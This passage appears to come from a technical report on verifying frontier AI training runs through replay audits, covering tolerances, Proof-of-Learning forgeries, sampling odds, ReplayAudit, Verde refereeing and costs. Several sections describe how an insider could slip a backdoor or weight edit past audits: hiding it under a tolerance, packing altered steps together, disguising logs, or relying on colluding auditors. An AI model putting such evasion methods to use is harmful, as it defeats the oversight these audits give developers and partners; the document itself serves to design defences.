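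## Exact and approximate matching between a record and its replay

An auditor who has replayed a stretch of training must decide whether the result agrees with the record. Under exact matching, the replayed training state must have the same bits as the recorded one, so the auditor can simply compare two hashes. Under approximate matching, the auditor measures how far apart the two states are and accepts the stretch if the distance stays within a tolerance:

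d(recorded state, replayed state) ≤ tolerance

The distance between a recorded checkpoint and its replay is usually calculated by squaring the difference in each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. If two recorded weights are 0.50 and −0.20 and the replay gives 0.53 and −0.16, the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The auditor can't calculate this distance from a hash, so they need the recorded checkpoint itself.

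### Setting a tolerance from honest noise

A tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest runs, or the auditor will accuse honest trainers. It also has to be much smaller than the distance between unrelated models, or almost anything will pass. The consortium could find the lower limit by running the same stretch of training several times on both clusters and noting the largest difference.

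*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured both limits on small image classifiers. For the upper limit, it used the distance between two models trained from scratch with different starting weights and batch orders. When a ResNet-20 training run was replayed one step at a time, starting each step from the recorded weights, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. When the whole run of 78,000 steps was replayed from the same start and with the same batches, the error reached 95.5%, so the honest replay ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model.

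Approximate matching therefore works only over short stretches that begin at recorded checkpoints. Jia and colleagues went further and concluded that an auditor can't reproduce a whole run at all. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error only to 56.9% for ResNet-20 and didn't reduce it for the larger ResNet-50. OPEN-1B and CertiSum have since overturned Jia and colleagues' conclusion.

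### How much a tolerance can hide

A single distance gives an auditor little information about which weights differ. Suppose noise alone changes each of the consortium model's trillion weights by about one millionth. The total distance is then 1, and the auditor sets the tolerance at 1.5 to leave a margin. An insider could move 10,000 chosen weights by 0.01 each, which is 10,000 times the usual noise. These changes also have a distance of 1. The squares of the two distances add, so the total is √2, or about 1.41, which is within the tolerance, and the stretch passes.

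The auditor could also limit the change in any single weight. That would catch this edit, but not one spread thinly over many weights.

Small changes can also add up across stretches. Each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, which already contains any earlier deviations, so the comparison measures only the deviation added in that stretch. If an insider pushed the weights in the same direction by a distance δ in each of the 2,000 stretches, the pushes would total 2,000δ, while honest noise of the same size in random directions would total only about √2,000 × δ, or 45δ. Both figures ignore how later training responds, which could shrink or enlarge the change. An auditor could look for this drift by adding up the differences from many stretches, but this requires replaying a large part of the run.

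### Proof-of-Learning and its critics

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning for two situations. In one, someone has stolen a model and claims to have trained it, and the real owner needs evidence. In the other, a developer pays strangers to do part of the training and wants to know whether they did the work. The procedure has five steps:

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples.
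2. The trainer encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The auditor checks the starting weights. A statistical test compares supposedly random weights with the distribution that the trainer named. Weights taken from an earlier model need a proof of their own.
4. For each pass through the data, the auditor picks the few stretches in which the weights changed most and replays them.
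5. The auditor accepts the log if every replayed stretch ends within the tolerance.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) restates the standard: a log is valid if every recorded state is within the tolerance of the state that the update rule produces from the previous one. The auditor checks only some of these steps. Honest updates tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues checked the steps with the largest changes, expecting a forger's shortcuts to show up as big jumps.

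They counted the scheme as secure if forging a log takes at least as much computation as training the model. This makes sense against a thief, who wants to avoid the expense of training. But the consortium's insider already has the cluster and the budget, and would be willing to do extra work to hide a change.

The scheme turned out to be weak even against thieves. Rui Zhang and colleagues reported successful forgeries in 2021. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a group that includes all seven of the scheme's creators, examined them in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They found that these forgeries worked only with loose settings, such as a tolerance that let a model differ by 10% after 100 steps. The attack failed when the interval and tolerance were both ten times smaller. But the group then found forgeries that took much less computation and worked across different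 settings, and traced them to two weaknesses.

A forger can exploit a fixed tolerance for differences between the record and the replay. Jia and colleagues suggested setting the tolerance near the average size of a few training updates. If the weights change by less than that during a stretch of training, the auditor can't distinguish a real update from an invented one by comparing weights. In tests on the same kinds of image classifier, forged logs passed even when the auditor replayed every update. A forger can also exploit a predictable choice of which stretches to replay. A trainer who knows that the auditor will replay the stretches with the largest changes can train honestly on those and invent the rest.

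The repair for the first weakness is to scale the tolerance to the update:

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change in the weights over a stretch of training, g′ is the replayed change, and the bars denote length. The rule limits how much the two changes can differ in both direction and size. Setting α to 1 stopped all the attacks known at the time, but it lets the two changes point up to 60° apart. Setting α to 0.01 reduces that limit to about 0.6°.

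Choosing stretches at random after the trainer has committed to the record fixes the second weakness. Fang and colleagues recommend that the commitment also cover the data, so that nobody can invent suitable examples later.

Approximate matching still isn't provably secure. Fang and colleagues show that accepting a given share of honest steps requires a minimum tolerance, while limiting the share of forged steps accepted sets a maximum. If the maximum is below the minimum, no tolerance meets both goals. This happens when an insider's change is smaller than the noise between an honest record and its replay. Nobody knows how to calculate the best tolerance in practice, because that noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. Repeating the replay many times would give a better estimate of the typical result, but the record is still one noisy run, so a small deviation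 in it could be innocent.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a more determined opponent: a trainer who lies about which data went into a model and may use any feasible amount of computation to support the lie. They call a protocol that catches this a Proof-of-Training-Data, and offer a set of checks as a first attempt at one.

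The first check fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer computes the random seed from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order. The trainer therefore can't craft a document to push the weights in a particular direction at a particular step, because the weights at that step are unknown when the trainer fixes the data. The number r lets an honest trainer try several seeds, but it also leaves about four billion to choose from, unless the partners pick r together after fixing the data.

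The second check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.18 to 3.00. The passage's memorization, which is the held-out average minus its own loss, rises from 0.02 to 0.20. This suggests that the trainer used the passage between the two checkpoints. One passage is weak evidence because some passages are easier to predict than others, so the auditor samples many.

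The same measurement gives an upper estimate of how much declared data the trainer skipped. The auditor finds the jump size below which 10% of held-out passages fall. If only 0.5% of the declared training passages fall below that size, the trainer skipped at most about 0.5/10, or 5%, of them.

The auditor also looks for sudden changes in held-out loss and unusually large moves between checkpoints, then selects suspicious stretches for replay, along with some chosen at random. The replay uses a tolerance scaled to the size of the weight change, much as Fang and colleagues recommend.

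#### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps. Memorization of each segment of the data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. They found the same pattern in EleutherAI's Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, for which EleutherAI had published the exact data order. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It faded late in training for the smallest Pythia model, but remained visible in the largest even with a sample of 0.1% of the data. This is encouraging for frontier models, though the consortium's model is a thousand times larger than the largest one tested.

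They then simulated cheating on GPT-2:

| What the trainer hides | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the records of two different runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of segments before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | The blended checkpoints lack the usual memorization pattern |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The estimate of skipped data rises |
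| Adding undeclared data to one segment | A larger weight change than usual, confirmed by replay |

The last row is closest to the consortium's problem. The memorization test found nothing there, because an auditor can't test for passages they don't know exist. Replay exposed the extra data, but the smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect additions small enough to plant a backdoor, or small edits to the weights that might do the same. A trainer might also hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, though Choi and colleagues leave open whether this would work without harming the model.

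#### Where the 1.3% comes from

Choi and colleagues put the added cost of their new checks at as little as 1.3% of the original run. At each checkpoint, the auditor needs losses for four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment. Two are the segment's own passages, scored before and after training on them, one comes from the rest of the training data, and one is held-out text. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same passage, so the total is

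4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013

This would occupy the consortium's full cluster for about 32 hours, not counting the replay needed to confirm a suspicion. Replaying 20 of the 2,000 stretches would add another 1%.

Choi and colleagues call their checks heuristics and don't claim to have proved them secure. But the checks are useful alongside exact matching because they use little compute and cover every stretch of training, including those the auditor never replays.

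### Whether a second record could fit the same weights

Even if training on the declared data produces the recorded weights, training on other data might produce them too. The trainer could then train on one dataset and declare the other. Choi and colleagues call a record unique if the trainer can't find such an alternative.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues raised this problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), a paper on removing a person's data from a trained model. A training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with one weight, a batch with gradients 1 and 3 has an average of 2, and so does a batch with gradients 0 and 4. Larger models have many more gradient values to match, but Thudi and colleagues found that a trainer can often replace examples and still get nearly the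 same update, which they call forging. A company could use someone's data, deny it, and produce a record that supports the denial.

Under approximate matching, an insider who trained on a poisoned batch could forge the record by declaring a clean batch whose update matches the real one within the tolerance. According to Thudi and colleagues, a successful check shows that the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the declared computation produced exactly that checkpoint.

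Exact matching rejects a batch that merely comes close. Thudi and colleagues argue that a different batch could still match exactly, because computers store weights with limited digits, so updates that are close enough become identical. At the consortium's scale, though, a match that would help the insider looks very unlikely. A batch of 100 million tokens, at about 17 bits per token, contains 1.7 billion bits. The training state that follows it contains 12 terabytes, or 96 trillion bits. Even if the insider could try every possible batch, the results would cover a vanishingly small share of the possible states. Fang and colleagues explain why one published forgery never worked by making a similar comparison between the 3,072 values in a small image and the 270,000 in an update to ResNet-20.

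This counting argument is not a proof, and it has exceptions. For example, if the software skips any update whose gradient is too large, two different batches that both trigger the rule leave the same weights. But such a coincidence gains the insider little. If clean data lead to exactly the recorded bits, then honest training on those data would have produced the same model, whatever the insider actually did. Someone could still have chosen the declared data for their effect on the model, and no form of matching can rule that out. In a copyright or privacy dispute, it also still matters whose data the developer actually used.

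A trainer might also invent an entire training history. If a fixed seed determines the starting weights, the trainer has to find a path from them to weights that already exist. Fang and colleagues tried this with small image classifiers and failed. In their tests, no single training image moved a newly initialized model closer to the target. The weight vectors of separately trained copies of ResNet-20 ended up about 71 apart, although the vector for one copy had a length of only about 55.

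Choi and colleagues give a theoretical argument that trying random seeds until one leads to a particular set of weights should be hopeless. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the model's behaviour. A layer with 10 hidden units has 3.6 million such arrangements, and frontier models have thousands of units per layer. A random start is equally likely to lead to any arrangement. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which they do not prove. It fails for simple linear models, where every start leads to the same solution.

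### Choosing a rule for the consortium

The strongest argument for approximate matching is that it is easier to use in practice. Both schemes work with ordinary training software, though they need extra logging and Proof-of-Training-Data also needs a fixed seed. The auditor can use different hardware from the trainer, which may matter more than a bit-for-bit match to a partner who distrusts the trainer's supplier. Exact matching limits the choice of hardware or slows the run, and a single faulty chip or forgotten log entry is enough to cause a mismatch.

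How much the tolerance matters depends on how much the opponent needs to change. A well-chosen tolerance has a fair chance of exposing a thief, who has to invent most of a training run, or a developer hiding a banned dataset, who has to conceal a lot of training. An insider who wants a backdoor may need only a small change, and both Fang and colleagues and Choi and colleagues leave that case unsolved. Under exact matching, any undeclared change that alters even one bit of a replayed checkpoint produces a mismatch, so nobody has to decide whether the change was large enough to matter.

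The consortium should therefore require exact matching when it replays stretches of training on a second cluster of the same design. A few approximate replays on another vendor's chips would miss small edits but could still reveal a large fault in a closed-source library that both clusters use.

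## How much of a run must be re-executed to catch an altered step

Exact matching exposes an altered step only if the auditor replays that step. An auditor who replays only part of a run therefore needs to know how likely the sample is to include an altered step. This depends more on how widely the insider spread the altered steps than on how many there are.

### The chance of picking an altered stretch

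Suppose a run has N stretches, an insider altered k of them, and the auditor picks s at random after the trainer has committed to the record. Write C(N, s) for the number of ways to choose s stretches from N. Of these samples, C(N − k, s) contain no altered stretch, so the chance that the auditor picks at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

For example, there are 120 ways to choose three stretches from ten. If two of the ten are altered, 56 of those choices include neither, so the auditor's chance of picking at least one altered stretch is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

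In the consortium's run, replaying 20 of the 2,000 stretches takes a day on an equivalent cluster and gives the auditor a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. If the insider altered 300 steps, the chance is about 96% when each is in a different stretch, but about 3% when they are consecutive and fill three stretches.

An insider can concentrate changes in a few steps because altering one step doesn't make later steps fail a replay. If someone edits the weights at step 120,050, every later step still updates the edited weights correctly, so only one transition breaks the rule S(t+1) = F(S(t), B(t)). Xia and colleagues therefore count the steps that a check would reject, rather than all the steps whose results the alteration affected.

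The number of stretches needed for a 90% chance of detection shows how much this matters:

| Altered stretches | Stretches to replay | Time on an equal cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 90 days |
| 3 | 1,072 | 54 days |
| 10 | 411 | 21 days |
| 100 | 45 | 2.3 days |
| 300 | 15 | 18 hours |

Published examples tend to resemble the lower rows. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, uses the example of an attacker who alters 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. A client who checks 1% of the blocks then has about a 65% chance of finding an altered one. This is a reasonable model of a contractor who saves money by doing less training than promised, since small savings aren't worth the risk. But an insider who can write to the weights needs to alter only one step, and the chance of detecting it is the share of the run that the auditor replays.

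Packing altered steps together helps less if the auditor replays shorter stretches. Replaying 2,000 single steps chosen at random, instead of 20 stretches of 100, would take the same amount of computing and would include at least one of the 300 packed steps about 95% of the time. It would still miss a single altered step 99% of the time. The auditor would also need a starting state for each chosen step, and saving a checkpoint at every step would take 2.4 exabytes. The trainer could rebuild the missing states from stored checkpoints, but only by repeating more than a third of the run.

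The auditor can also check some parts of the run more heavily. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), on verifying privacy-preserving training, gives the formula for a scheme in which the auditor checks step t with probability p(t):

P = 1 − the product of (1 − p(t)) over all altered steps

Suppose the partners think that later training would wear away an early change. They could use half of their 20 replays on the last 200 stretches, which raises the chance of catching a single alteration there from 1% to 5% but lowers it to about 0.6% in the other 1,800. This helps only if the insider gains more from a late change. An insider who could succeed at any point and guessed the weighting would alter an earlier stretch.

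Sampling can also cause false alarms when the partners use approximate matching. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate this risk in *OVIG*, a scheme for checking outsourced post-training, using the same formula but replacing k with the number of honest stretches that exceed the tolerance. If noise alone pushed 10 of the consortium's 2,000 stretches over the limit, an audit of 20 would falsely flag an honest trainer about 10% of the time. Replaying more stretches would catch more tampering but also raise more false alarms. Exact matching avoids this tradeoff if the software is deterministic and the log is complete.

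Even a small chance of detection can deter someone who has enough to lose. Su and colleagues have the provider pay a deposit, which it forfeits if any sampled stretch fails. Their sampled audits added 14.3% to the computing in a test on a language model. Xia and colleagues work out how large a penalty has to be. If undetected cheating brings a gain G and detection costs the cheater L, cheating loses money on average when

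L / G > (1 − P) / P

At a 1% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain to deter cheating. A contract might impose such a penalty on a supplier who hopes to save a few hours of computing. It is much less likely to deter an employee who plants a backdoor for a government, because no contract can impose a penalty 99 times as large as the government's gain.

### ReplayAudit

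Xia and colleagues built ReplayAudit to test sampled replay on real language models. A client hires a provider to fine-tune a model using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. After the provider seals the record, the auditor picks steps at random, loads the last checkpoint before each one, and replays training from there to the chosen step. At every replayed step, the auditing program compares the full training state, the loss and the size of the update with the record.

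Each replay runs from a checkpoint to the step the auditor picked, so it can also catch an alteration in the few steps between. In one calculation for a 200-step run with five skipped updates, ten random picks included at least one skipped update 23% of the time, while the replays passed through at least one 55% of the time. Replaying the extra steps makes the audit slower. The prototype replayed 395 steps to check all 100 steps of a shorter run because it handled each target separately and repeated much of the work.

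In the main demonstration, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps. They planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The audit randomly selected ten steps, including 35 and 51 but not 19. The auditing program accepted the first seven it checked and stopped at step 35, where the record listed an update of size zero and the replay gave 0.085. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 found the other two faults. Although the random audit stopped early, it took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. A sampled audit of a short run takes a long time relative to the training because the program must load the model and replay the steps before each target.

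ReplayAudit requires each replayed step to match the original exactly. Across several runs, the software reproduced all 2,100 steps that it replayed: 900 on Qwen2.5-7B, 900 on Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B. The replays used the same type of accelerator and the same software as the original runs. In the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B runs, deterministic training changed next-token accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points. No run was longer than 300 steps, and training changed only an add-on to the model, so these results are weak evidence about a full pre-training run on thousands of accelerators.

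Determinism slowed the provider's training much more than the record-keeping did. The slowdown depended strongly on the length of the text sequences:

| Tokens per sequence | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| 1,024 | 36.6% | 25.3% |
| 2,048 | 77.4% | 49.5% |

Even the smallest of these figures is far above the 2% listed for NVIDIA's Megatron Core.

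#### Looking first at suspicious steps

ReplayAudit can also use the training log to choose which steps to check. It scores each step by how unusual its change in loss and update size were. About 80% of the checked steps come from the 15% with the highest scores, and the auditor draws the rest at random from the remaining steps.

Xia and colleagues compared this with uniform sampling on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. For each kind of fault, they calculated how many picks would give at least a 90% chance of landing on an altered step, then timed audits of that size on an honest run:

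| Planted fault | Altered steps in the high-scoring group | Picks, uniform and guided | Median audit time, uniform and guided | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 and 12 | 265 s and 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate multiplied by four at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 and 6 | 189 s and 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 and 46 | 265 s and 365 s | +38% |

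Guided sampling saved time when the fault disturbed the log but wasted time otherwise. Skipped updates were hard to spot in the larger model too. In three 200-step runs, only 1 of 15 reached the high-scoring group, fewer than expected by chance.

The savings are also larger than a real auditor should expect, because Xia and colleagues set the number of picks using their knowledge of the planted faults, which an auditor wouldn't have. The provider also writes the log, so an insider who understands the scoring rule can disguise altered steps. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the altered steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps entered the high-scoring group, and guided sampling needed 92 picks where uniform sampling needed 74. The consortium would do better to keep its full random sample and also replay suspicious stretches, since extra checks can't reduce the chance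 of catching a well-hidden change.

#### What incomplete records let through

A provider could exploit other omissions besides missing batch hashes. In tests on a tiny model, Xia and colleagues found that the provider could fine-tune a different base model unnoticed if there was no fingerprint of the agreed settings and starting model. The provider could also forge the last checkpoint without a hash of each one.

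An earlier version of the auditing program also didn't require the replay to start from the last sealed checkpoint, and it accepted two forged records that the later version rejected. The consortium's auditor should likewise refuse a starting state that the trainer supplies from the middle of a stretch, unless its hash was already in the sealed record. Otherwise the trainer could hand over a state from just after the alteration, and the replay would match.

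### Dividing the whole run among auditors

The partners have to replay nearly all of the run to have a high chance of catching a single altered step. Different auditors can replay different stretches at the same time, because each stretch can start from a checkpoint. Ten clusters, each equal to the trainer's, could cover the consortium's 100-day run in ten days. If the first stretch starts from the agreed initial weights, and each stretch ends at the state where the next begins, matches on all 2,000 stretches amount to a replay of the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues propose this kind of collective audit for OPEN-1B.

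The work goes much further if someone assigns the stretches. When the partners give each of the 2,000 stretches to one auditor, the audit covers everything and uses as much computing as one full run. If the auditors instead make 2,000 independent random choices, some stretches get several checks and others none. The chance that nobody picks a particular stretch is

(1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 37%

so about 740 stretches go unchecked. Covering every stretch this way would take about 16,400 picks on average, more than eight full runs.

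Some auditors may be dishonest. Suppose that auditors who would cover for the insider do 20% of the checking. If each stretch goes to r auditors drawn at random, an altered stretch escapes only when all r are dishonest, which happens with probability 0.2^r. The table gives the chance that one altered stretch escapes, for the same total computing:

| Total computing, in full runs | Assigned, all auditors honest | Random choice, all honest | Assigned, 20% dishonest | Random choice, 20% dishonest |
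|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 37% | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 0% | 14% | 4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 0.8% | 9% |

Stretches of the run must be assigned to checkers only after the trainer has committed to the record, because an insider who knew beforehand which stretches an accomplice would check could alter a step in one of those. In a small consortium, the partners can do better than random assignment by giving every stretch to two different members. If at most one member would cover for the insider, this guarantees that an honest member checks every stretch.

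These figures assume that one honest auditor is enough. This is reasonable under exact matching, because an auditor who reports a mismatch names a particular stretch, and any other member with a suitable cluster can replay it in 72 minutes to confirm the mismatch or expose a false accusation. *Coded State Machine* (2019) applies this principle to networks of untrusted computers. It appoints enough auditors to make the chance of having no honest one very small, since one can locate the fraud for everyone else. If a third of a large pool were dishonest, reducing that chance to below one in a million would take 13 auditors for each stretch, and 13 times the computation of the original run.

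Schemes that rely on a majority vote give less protection for the same work than schemes that need only one honest auditor. Su and colleagues assume that most members of the auditing committee are honest. If 20% of auditors are dishonest and three check each stretch, at least two of the three will be dishonest about 10% of the time, while all three will be dishonest 0.8% of the time.

An auditor who can see the recorded hash at the end of a stretch could also copy it and claim a match without running anything. The partners could prevent this by giving each auditor only the starting checkpoint and the recorded inputs, and revealing the final hash after the auditor has submitted one. They would have to assign neighbouring stretches to different auditors, because an auditor could hash the starting checkpoint of one stretch to get the final hash of the stretch before it.

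### Two full runs and a referee

A second team can also cover every step by repeating the whole computation from the declared inputs. If training is bitwise reproducible and the final hashes agree, the comparison covers all 200,000 steps. If the hashes disagree, a referee can decide which run is wrong without training a model.

*Verde* adapts this idea, called refereed delegation, from earlier work on ordinary computer programs. If two runs start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step where they differ, and the simplest way to find it is bisection. Suppose the trainer's run of 200,000 steps contains the change at step 120,050 and the second team's run is unaltered. The referee compares hashes from step 100,000, and they agree. At step 150,000 they differ, so the referee tries step 125,000, where they differ again, then step 112,500, where they agree. Each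 comparison halves the remaining range, so 18 are enough to find the first disputed step. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that the referee has to check only the first difference, because both sides agree on everything before it.

*Verde*'s own procedure needs fewer rounds. Each team divides the run into perhaps 20 parts and sends the referee all the hashes at once. The referee finds the first part in which they disagree, both teams re-run that part and save hashes at shorter intervals, and the process repeats until a single step remains. With 20 parts at each level, a team repeats

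1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + …

of its run, or about 5%. With 100 parts it repeats about 1% but has to store more checkpoints. The consortium already has 2,000 checkpoints, so each team would need to re-run only one stretch of 100 steps, and not even that if it had kept a hash for every step.

The referee then narrows the dispute further. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications and weight updates, each of which takes the results of earlier ones. Both teams list the operations in an agreed order, with hashes of everything that goes into and comes out of each one. These lists form the leaves of the Merkle tree whose root serves as the step's hash, so neither team can change its account at this stage. The referee finds the first entry that differs and decides the dispute according to the kind of difference:

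- If the teams list different operations, the referee looks up the correct one in the agreed model definition.
- If the inputs differ, the referee asks each team to prove that its input came from the agreed starting state or from an earlier operation. Only an honest team can do so.
- If the inputs agree but the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation.

An insider at the trainer who edits the weights after step 120,050 can't hide the change from the referee. If the insider records the true result of that step and then uses the edited weights in the next one, they can't prove where those inputs came from. If they record the edited weights as the optimizer's output, the referee repeats the update and gets a different result.

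According to *Verde*, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and can split a large operation into smaller ones if necessary. Gensyn's summary of *Verde* suggests that the referee could be a jury of verifiers or a program on a blockchain. For the consortium, the referee could be a member that can't afford a large cluster, so the smaller partners could take part in the audit without having to trust the larger ones.

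The second run takes at least as much computation as the first, and reproducible arithmetic adds more. In tests in 32-bit arithmetic on an A100 GPU, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer with reproducible arithmetic than in ordinary PyTorch. *Verde* estimates that a cryptographic proof that the training was correct would add far more, taking at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. The tests used one GPU at a time, and the paper leaves training across many GPUs to later work, so nobody has shown the dispute procedure working on a run like the consortium's.

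Disputes are harder to settle if honest runs can differ. In nondeterministic training, the referee would usually find the first difference within a step or two of the start, and it would just be rounding noise. *TAO* (2025) deals with this by giving each operation its own tolerance and searching for the first result outside it. The referee then tests that operation against a theoretical limit on rounding error. Where the limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes based on the range of errors seen in honest runs, so the method again needs an honest majority.

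*Verde* guarantees that the referee accepts the honest result if at least one team is honest. If both teams are dishonest and report different results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. If they report the same false result, their hashes match, so nobody calls the referee.

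## Computing cost and access to secrets at frontier scale

A second full run of the consortium's model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and give more people access to the weights, data and code. Replaying a sample of the run is much cheaper, but the auditor still needs the code and a full set of weights.

### A budget for the consortium's run

At six operations per parameter per token, a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens take

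6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

or 6 × 10²⁰ for each of the 200,000 steps. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes 83 million accelerator-hours. Someone with one H100 can replay a step of OPEN-1B in about 15 minutes. A step of the consortium's run would take the same chip 17 days, even if its memory could hold the 12-terabyte training state. Checking single steps on consumer machines therefore doesn't carry over to a model of this size.

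The price of renting an H100 depends on the supplier and the contract. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a market average of $2.82 an hour for January 2026. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to a customer notice described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. AWS set its price for capacity reserved in advance in US regions at $5.19 from July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026).

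| Expense | Accelerator-hours | At $2.82 | At $4.50 | At $5.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying one stretch of 100 steps | 42,000 | $0.12 million | $0.19 million | $0.22 million |
| Replaying 1% of the run | 830,000 | $2.4 million | $3.8 million | $4.3 million |
| Replaying the whole run | 83 million | $235 million | $375 million | $433 million |
| Slowing the original run by 2% | 1.7 million | $4.7 million | $7.5 million | $8.7 million |
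| Slowing the original run by 10% | 8.3 million | $24 million | $38 million | $43 million |
| Making the original run take 5.2 times as long | 350 million | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion |

At Nebius's price, making the run deterministic, at a 2% slowdown, and replaying 1% of it would add about $11 million, or 3% of the cost of training, before storage and staff. The slowdown accounts for two-thirds of that sum, and the partners pay for it whether or not anyone audits the run. A slowdown as large as OPEN-1B's on six nodes (last row) would cost more than replaying the entire run four times on a matching cluster.

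Replaying 1% of the training run costs $3.8 million and gives only a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. A 90% chance would cost about $340 million.

These figures agree with estimates for a real model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s, and that published cost estimates for such a run range from $60 million to $120 million. The method used here gives $74 million for that run at the lowest price and $119 million at Nebius's price. The consortium's run is about three times as large. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer frontier runs may be much larger, and the cost of replay would grow in proportion.

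False alarms could raise the cost further. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Even at the lower rate, the consortium's run would contain about 830 silent errors. If each one changed the result, an honest stretch of training would match its replay only 43% of the time, because an error could occur in either run. The two studies cited for this rate examined ordinary processors, so the true rate for accelerators may be very different.

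The partners should still expect some mismatches that don't come from tampering. With a recorded hash for every step, the auditor can find the first step that differs and repeat only that one, for about $1,900. If the repeat matches the record, the auditor's hardware caused the mismatch. If it matches the auditor's first replay, either the trainer's hardware made an error or someone changed the result, and the partners have to test the machine named in the log.

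### Finding a cluster

An auditor with enough money may still be unable to rent a suitable cluster. AWS (2026) offers reservations of one to 64 servers for up to six months. At eight accelerators per server, the largest reservation has 512 accelerators, about 1.5% as many as the trainer used. Such a cluster could replay about 1.5% of the original run in the 100 days that run took. Each stretch would take 3.4 days, and 20 stretches would take 68 days.

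The training state would fit on 512 H100s, but the software would have to emulate the larger cluster's layout to produce an exact match, as OPEN-1B's software does. Without such software, the auditor needs about 35,000 identical chips for a day, and few organisations have that many to spare.

The rental market was tight during 2026, even for much smaller orders. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer in China found no supplier for a three-month rental in early September despite offering up to 100,000 yuan a month per server, when the highest price in its index was 87,000 yuan. Prices can also change between planning an audit and running it. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing a 35% rise in H100 rents since January, and AWS's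 *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* announces another price revision for October.

The auditor would probably have to be another frontier developer, a large cloud company or a government with its own cluster. It could instead borrow the trainer's cluster, where 20 stretches would take one day. The auditor could install separately built software, choose the machines and restart them from a clean state, but the trainer's employees would still control the building and the network, and might have tampered with the firmware. This arrangement protects the trainer's secrets best, because none have to leave the site, but it is also the least independent.

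### What an auditor gets to see

The data for one stretch of training take up only about 40 gigabytes, so sharing them exposes little of the dataset, though even a small part may contain personal or licensed material. The auditor also needs the training code and a full checkpoint, and a checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model.

Dividing the audit among many organisations spreads the computing but increases the number of places from which the model could leak. Suppose ten members each replay 200 randomly assigned stretches of the training run, starting each from a saved checkpoint. The chance that a given member receives none from the last 5% of the run is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 30,000, so every member will almost certainly hold a nearly finished model. Some members may be entitled to the weights anyway, but a thief could target the least secure of the ten sites.

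The partners could give late stretches of the training run only to the member with the best security, but an accomplice there would then know in advance which part of the run they could hide tampering in.

### A jointly guarded data centre

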